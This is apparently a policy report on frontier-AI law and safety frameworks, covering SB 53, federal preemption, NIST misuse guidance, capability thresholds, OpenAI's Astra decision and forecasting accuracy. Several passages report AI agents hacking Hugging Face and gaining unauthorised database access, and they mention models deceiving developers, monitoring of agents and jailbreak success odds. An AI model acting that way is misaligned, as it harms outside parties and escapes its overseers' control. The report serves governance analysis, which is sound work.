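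Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill with a similar emergency provision. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to warn the Commerce Department of an impending catastrophe, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the release. Both proposals apply only when the danger is close. They might not cover a foreseeable risk that is further off, such as a model that will probably help someone make a pathogen next year, once cheap laboratory robots reach the market.

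Senate negotiators have discussed a general duty of care that would let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The strictest of these proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, comes from outside Congress. The draft, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the draft mentions use as well as deployment, it could apply to a model that a company keeps for its own engineers, which a review tied to deployment might miss.

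As of early December, none of these proposals was law. House leaders had referred the American AI Security Act to two committees, and in September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

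*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the next Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

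### Can the federal government override the states?

Much of the argument in Washington is about whether a federal law should replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts these steps.

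In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already displaces some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this, and that a president can't abolish state laws by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far has been a statute. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but before any court ruled. SB 53 therefore remains in force.

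As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In the bill's earlier draft, preemption would have lasted three years, and Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones. On 19 November she instead proposed a "floor" that would leave more protective state laws in force. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes the three-year version because new risks may appear in the meantime. He called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

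### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for laws like SB 53 is that lawmakers need evidence they do not yet have. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, describes an evidence dilemma much like Collingridge's, between acting in ignorance and acting too late. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to publish is also easy to correct if it proves mistaken.

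The Carnegie study finds that the risks became much less hypothetical in the year after SB 53 passed, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. This sympathetic assessment comes from people close to the subject. Singer also worked on the California report that proposed the approach, and other contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the companies' reports. These findings do not show that disclosure has made any model safer.

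Gaps in incident reporting are a serious problem for a law meant to gather evidence. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so the company may have had no duty under this heading to tell California. A separate heading covers models that deceive their developers, but it has its own conditions. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's bill in 2024. In August it asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

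Critics also doubt that the state can verify what it receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with its own ten principles and found that the law matched them only partially or vaguely. Audits like those in Illinois would answer much of this criticism.

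One objection to disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 is that they do not require a developer to withhold a dangerous model. Suppose an Oakland company's tests show that its model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and the company reports this result and releases the model the same day. If its safety framework did not promise to withhold such a model, the company has probably complied with SB 53, though a court might later find it negligent. If the framework did make that promise, the company could remove it, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days. In September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

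Defenders of disclosure can answer that public embarrassment, customers and insurers would deter the Oakland company, and that an official with the power to forbid a release may know less about the model than its developer does. Both points are reasonable for moderate risks but weaker for a nerve agent recipe, where one release may be enough to cause the harm and embarrassment would come too late. A legislature would seem to need no further evidence to prohibit a release that the developer's own tests had shown to be catastrophic. It could add this narrow prohibition to a disclosure law, and the prohibition would require less foresight than SB 1047 did because it would apply only to dangers that someone had already found.

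The technology industry objects that even disclosure is a burden, particularly when every state has its own rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate covers all state AI laws, not just the frontier ones, and roughly $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group's economist assumed. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, worries most about small businesses, but the frontier laws barely affect them because most of the duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiating the Illinois law.

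His complaint about inconsistency is stronger. A company that discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen a model's weights and caused a death will have until 4 March to report it in Illinois and until 16 March in California, unless there is an imminent danger to others. It can meet both deadlines by meeting the earlier one. Differences in definitions are more troublesome, because an event may be reportable in one state but not in another, and lawyers would have to decide where to report it while engineers were still finding out what had happened.

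## How can a company assess an AI model before it is finished?

Under European and American law, AI developers can choose most of their own methods for finding dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, has published the most detailed public advice on method. The leading developers list in their safety frameworks the abilities that would make them delay or restrict a model.

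### From a forecast to a release decision

In January 2025 NIST published the second draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a voluntary guide to preventing deliberate misuse. NIST accepts that dangerous capabilities are difficult to predict, even from a model's size and training compute. It therefore advises developers to begin by assessing proxy models, which are models already in use whose abilities are probably close to those of the planned one.

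Suppose a company in Denver plans a model with five times the training compute of its last one. Under the draft, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It forecasts the new model's abilities from its last model and from a competitor's stronger one. It also looks at how often people misused those models and how well their safeguards worked. The less certain the forecast, the more often the company should test during training.
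2. Before training, it lists who might misuse the model and how. One entry is a gang that wants to lock the files of town governments and demand ransoms. The gang must choose a town, find a flaw in its software, write a program to exploit the flaw, lock the files and collect the money. Judging by earlier models, the new one could help with the flaw and the program.
3. It estimates how likely and how large the harm is, counting only what the model would add to existing tools. If gangs already attack 40 towns a year and the model would raise this to 55, the model adds 15 attacks. At $2 million each, that is $30 million a year.
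4. It decides how much risk to accept, say $10 million a year, and plans safeguards to match. If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, it should not develop the model until it has made theft unlikely enough.
5. It measures the model's abilities during and after training, starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. A red team, a group that tries to misuse the model as an attacker would, also tests the safeguards.
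6. It decides on release. If the safeguards would stop 80 per cent of the extra attacks, $6 million of harm a year remains, which is within the limit. But attackers keep learning after release, so NIST suggests a margin of safety. If the company doubles its estimate to allow for this, the risk is $12 million, and it should add safeguards, delay, or release the model to fewer people.

All of these figures are invented, and a real company's figures would often be little more reliable. NIST acknowledges that developers may lack the expertise to judge some threats, particularly chemical and biological ones, because experts guard the information closely. Realistic tests may also be too dangerous to run.

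The company should compare the costs and benefits of each safeguard, and it may set a higher limit on risk if it expects the model to do more good. If the Denver company finds that its model would also help towns repair flaws before gangs discover them, it might raise its limit to $15 million, which would make a risk of $12 million acceptable. The main guidelines contain no method for estimating such benefits, so an optimistic company could raise its limit a lot.

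### What the commenters disputed

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. One dispute was about which models the guide should cover. In a submission with the same title as the draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues, mostly at the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted at least 180 public models with tens of billions of parameters and thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. They suggested naming some models that were clearly covered, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some that were clearly not.

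They also objected to basing the release decision on a comparison between estimated risk and a risk limit, as in the Denver example. They wanted NIST to allow capability thresholds as well. A developer can test whether a model finds flaws in town software, but not how many gangs will use it next year.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, welcomed the second draft's advice on benefits as more robust than before. But it wanted developers to consult independent experts throughout, because employees have a stake in the result. It said some of those experts should be social scientists, who know more than engineers about how criminals behave. CDT also warned that monitoring for misuse could become an excuse to read everyone's conversations.

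In the second draft, NIST put more emphasis on marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what people could already do. This is fair to developers, but it can miss harm that builds up as models improve in small steps. If ten successive models each raise the number of attacks by 10 per cent, and each developer compares its model only with the one before, no single release looks alarming, even though there are 2.6 times as many attacks after all ten.

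NIST seems never to have published a final version of the guide. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and five days later President Trump revoked the executive order on which the draft was partly based. The comment period closed that March. A year later, NIST's website still presented the document as a draft.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on capability thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the model's progress along that route. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

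| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to make known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
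| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

When a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it promises safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough, the company says it will "halt further development" until it has done so. OpenAI starts work on the safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

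OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The fixed comparison with 2021 avoids the problem of small steps. OpenAI can still relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

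"Severe harm" in OpenAI's framework means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that could help someone kill 500 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under state law but fall short of severe harm under OpenAI's framework, though the company says its other safeguards cover smaller harms.

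In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework because it thought the problem needed a society-wide response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that such a document is meant to track risks long before they become problems. The EU's Code of Practice still covers large-scale manipulation.

Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels and lower alert levels. The alert levels should give warning before a model can reach a critical level between two rounds of tests. When a model reaches an alert level, the company prepares a response plan. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert level for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had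 not reached the critical level.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made the strongest promise of the three, which was to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company dropped this promise and rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and public plans for safety work. It would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

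The argument for the change is that a developer who stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. That could be true, and a promise the company did not expect to keep would have been worth little. But a developer in a close race is under the most pressure to cut corners, so the promise now lapses when outsiders would most want it kept. The two companies seemed to switch roles that August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training.

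### How far below the danger should the warning be?

A company that tests its models only occasionally has to allow for what happens between tests. Suppose that the ability to exploit software flaws doubles every four months and that the company tests for it every six months. Between two tests, the ability grows by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

Suppose a score of 100 is dangerous. A model that scores 36 today could exceed 100 before the next test, so the company should set the warning level at about 35.

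It would be wise to set the warning level lower still. If the new safeguards take another two months to build, the company must allow for eight months of growth, which is a factor of four, and the warning level falls to 25. If skilled users can get 50% more out of the model than the company's testers did, it falls to about 17. Testing more often allows a higher warning level. With a test every two months and the same two months to build safeguards, the ability can only double, so the warning level can be 50 before any allowance for skilled users.

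Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. To leave a margin, it planned to set its warning tests to allow for a sixfold increase.

The calculation is simpler than the real evidence, because no test has an exact score at which a model becomes dangerous, and progress may come in jumps. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into computer systems to find hidden text, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent by November. That is also an increase by a factor of 2.8, but it took three months. A low warning level has drawbacks too, because it will often delay harmless models, and staff who have sat through several false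 alarms may take the next one less seriously.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI had about six months' warning before the first model it thought might be Critical. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgement.

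OpenAI then restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, better protected its weights, and monitored all its work as an agent, including during training and testing. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. The threshold was only part of the reason. The two-week pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, which the company did not discover for a week, according to Fortune (2026).

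OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing programs to exploit known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

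This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the finding still required judgement. The Critical definition refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described only a few. The definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI's announcement used the slightly looser phrase "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI resolved these doubts against its own commercial interest, at least at this stage.

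The release followed on 3 September. OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Other customers got a version that refuses such requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Inside the company, monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

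OpenAI believed that these safeguards made the risk of severe harm small enough, but one of its own figures shows why this is hard to verify. In tests with requests designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past separate filters and avoid losing the account. Whether the system is safe enough therefore depends mostly on those other layers, which the refusal rate does not measure.

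It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise about Critical models. The 2025 framework called for a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI could answer that it had defined the new controls by then and stopped whatever did not meet them. On a stricter reading, the company specified the standard while it was already working with the model, which the halt was meant to prevent.

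### The burden of proof

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company must apply safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks the ability in question, so weak or unfinished tests favour caution. The same tests would favour going ahead if safeguards were required only once a model had demonstrably reached a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical, although it had not shown that it was.

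Suppose that a pause would cost a company $200 million and that going ahead with a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of damage. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent ($200 million divided by $20 billion). A company that waited until it thought the danger more likely than not would therefore wait far too long, even if its estimates were honest.

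Ruling out a capability is difficult, however. A model that fails at an attack 60 times in a row might still succeed in one attempt out of 20 on average, because a model with that success rate has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 60. A patient attacker can make thousands of attempts. Applied literally, the standard would stop every capable model, so a company has to decide how small a remaining chance it can ignore, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure for this.

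The stricter burden also applied only to the question of what Astra could do. To release the model, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards were sufficient, and the evidence for some of them was an absence of failures. OpenAI later revised its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to explain that seeing no failures in its tests of Astra's conduct does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

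Anthropic has applied the burden of proof differently to its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds. The first concerns whether a model can help people with basic technical training with known weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model gave such help, although it had not established that the model did. The second threshold concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic accepted that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that the model had not crossed this threshold.

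Anthropic demanded less evidence before acting on the danger from known pathogens than on the greater danger from novel ones. This difference has some justification, because a well-resourced group that works faster with a model's help has not necessarily made anything new, and the second threshold would lose its meaning if any substantial help counted. But a novel pathogen could do far more damage than a known one, and by the arithmetic above, a worse harm justifies acting on a smaller probability.

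### Companies as judges of their own models

The most common objection to these frameworks is that the same company writes the thresholds, applies them and can change them. Critics can point to OpenAI, which originally said that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). It replaced this limit in 2025, and in September 2026 it released Astra, a model at its highest level. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI says that Astra's remaining risk is low, so the change is smaller than it may appear. But outsiders can check a model's abilities more easily than a claim about remaining risk, so the company's promise has become harder to test.

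*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. The post also says the Critical threshold for cyberattacks sounds "extremely high". Less than seventeen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced that a model had reached that threshold, so models may soon reach a threshold that seems remote when a company sets it.

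Developers argue that nobody else has the necessary knowledge. NIST partly agrees, because the original developer has the most insight into how a model works and can act earliest. Only OpenAI had the unreleased Astra model and its training records, so a regulator relying on published information could not have raised the alarm on 7 August.

This is a good reason for the developer to run the tests, but not for it to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the Denver example, the company chose a limit of $10 million a year for losses that would fall on towns. Its engineers know more about the model than the towns do, but they don't know any better how much loss the towns should have to bear, and they may not know much about gangs.

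Handing the decision to governments would be difficult at present. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI and found most of them weaker in testing and verification than in setting up institutions. It calls for capability thresholds set in advance wherever the harm may be hard to reverse, but a government that cannot test a model would have to rely on the developer's account of it.

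Outside experts could take over parts of the assessment sooner. OpenAI already allows for independent testing, but only when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. It could require this testing for any model that might reach its Critical capability threshold. Companies could also promise not to loosen a threshold while they are assessing a model that may cross it. California's law allows such changes if the company publishes a justification.

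## How accurate has foresight of dangerous capabilities been?

Company thresholds and the EU's Code of Practice depend on forecasts of what AI models will be able to do. Forecasters have mostly expected models to pass difficult tests later than they did. But most forecasters overestimated how much models would help beginners in a study done in a real laboratory.

### Tests passed ahead of schedule

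In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gathered 169 forecasters to consider long-term threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of their shorter-term questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups significantly underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were further off.

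For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

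Forecasts of progress in programming were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert on another Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard coding problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a substantial underestimate. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The apparent error of several years therefore depended on a handful of problems, though it was in the usual direction. By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's overall impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

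Hacking ability has been hard to track even for specialists with access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

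A government that used the first estimate to plan a year ahead would have badly underestimated progress. Over 12 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of about 2.8 if it doubles every 8 months, but about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A ministry that had prepared for models able to do a three-hour task would have faced models able to do a six-hour one, even before the two newer models arrived.

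AISI did not present its curve as a prediction, and it acknowledges the limits of its measurements. Human experts had timed just over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the newest models succeeded at nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure how capable those models were. The tasks were also self-contained exercises. AISI's larger simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not show how a model would do against a bank with a security team.

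Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various people's forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so this result favors his position, but he judges his own forecasts too slow as well.

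The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. In February 2026, two of its authors estimated that actual progress on its numerical measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). A preliminary update in July raised this to 75 per cent, a rate at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. This is quite a small error for a scenario that many people considered wild.

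### The laboratory trial

Nearly all of those forecasts concern test scores, and a good score is only indirect evidence of danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure uplift, the help a tool gives beyond what a person could do without it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a short course on using language models.

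Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts:

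| Forecasters | Success with the internet alone | Success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. There were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups is not statistically reliable. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Whatever the cause, their poor predictions are a problem for rules that define foresight by what people with relevant expertise would expect, as American policy on biological research does.

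These forecasts also fit badly with the earlier ones. In the study of 46 experts, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virology team. AI then did so, yet the 77 forecasters, asked some months later about a similar disaster in 2028, gave a median of 0.3 per cent before they saw the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. The groups and questions differed, but people seem to have found the milestone less alarming once a model had passed it. Perhaps the first group expected AI to pass the test later than it did and also overestimated how much passing it would raise the risk.

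### What the trial leaves open

Too few people finished in either group for the trial to rule out that language models helped in 2025, let alone to show that they are harmless in the laboratory. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean they lowered success, to 2.62.

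The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Two in five of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. The trial also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist can ask better questions and spot more wrong answers.

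Participants used models that are now old: o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and others of that generation, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks. A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that this matters a good deal. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original count, 56 people with language models chose the right materials and 12 of them succeeded, so poor laboratory technique seemed to be the main obstacle. But the reanalysis found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, which puts the success rate among them at 41 per cent. Many of the failures therefore began with the plan, often because a model had given bad advice, and the reanalysis found that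 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

This fits the evidence from work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which beginners using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks as those with only the internet. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of participants with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly the models themselves would improve, so they may have corrected too far in response to the trial. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

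Good evidence of this kind also arrives late. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He wants a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. Such trials would help only with closed models, whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release.

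### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that now seems weak but could write a few fairly coherent paragraphs. It said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write abusive messages in bulk. It published a small version first and larger ones in May and August. That August, two computer science graduates released their own copy of the full model. OpenAI published its full version in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

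Many researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The absence of evidence of misuse during the nine-month staged release partly supports them, but some misuse could have gone unnoticed, since machine-written spam looks much like any other spam. OpenAI's caution may also have prevented some misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, defended the staged release as a way to give people time to study the risks. OpenAI's partners used that time to test whether readers believed the model's articles and whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda.

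OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2 correctly identified the kind of misuse but not the model that would make it practical. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much better later models. None of the campaigns seemed to have gained a large audience by using them. A developer who remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm could easily draw the wrong lesson, since delaying its release did little harm and was easy to reverse.

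### The question nobody had asked

In the cases so far, somebody had thought of the danger, but Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had spent years using machine learning to look for new medicines without considering that anyone might use the same methods to look for poisons. Then a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about misuse. To prepare, the company's researchers tried their software and found that within hours it could propose a large number of toxic molecules, including some known chemical weapons.

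Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck" them, and they called themselves naive. They had known vaguely of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but had assumed that these didn't apply to people who worked on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and nerve poisons had not made them think of misuse.

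The danger is easy to overstate, because the company made none of the molecules and its software only predicted that they would be toxic. A poisoner would still have to make and deliver one, and could already use known agents that are deadly enough. The case is still striking as evidence about foresight because it involved no difficult forecast. The researchers were experts in the properties that make a molecule harmful, and they found the answer almost as soon as somebody asked how their software could be misused. A legal duty to ask that question would have taken them perhaps a few days' work to meet.

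### Why is a particular ability hard to predict?

Developers can predict quite precisely how well a planned language model will predict the next word in a text. The model's average error, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds computing power during training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

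But the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, very little of which concerns, for example, flaws in hospital software. A developer can therefore predict the loss without knowing whether the model will be able to find such flaws, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will catch fire next year without knowing which ones. OpenAI accepted that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

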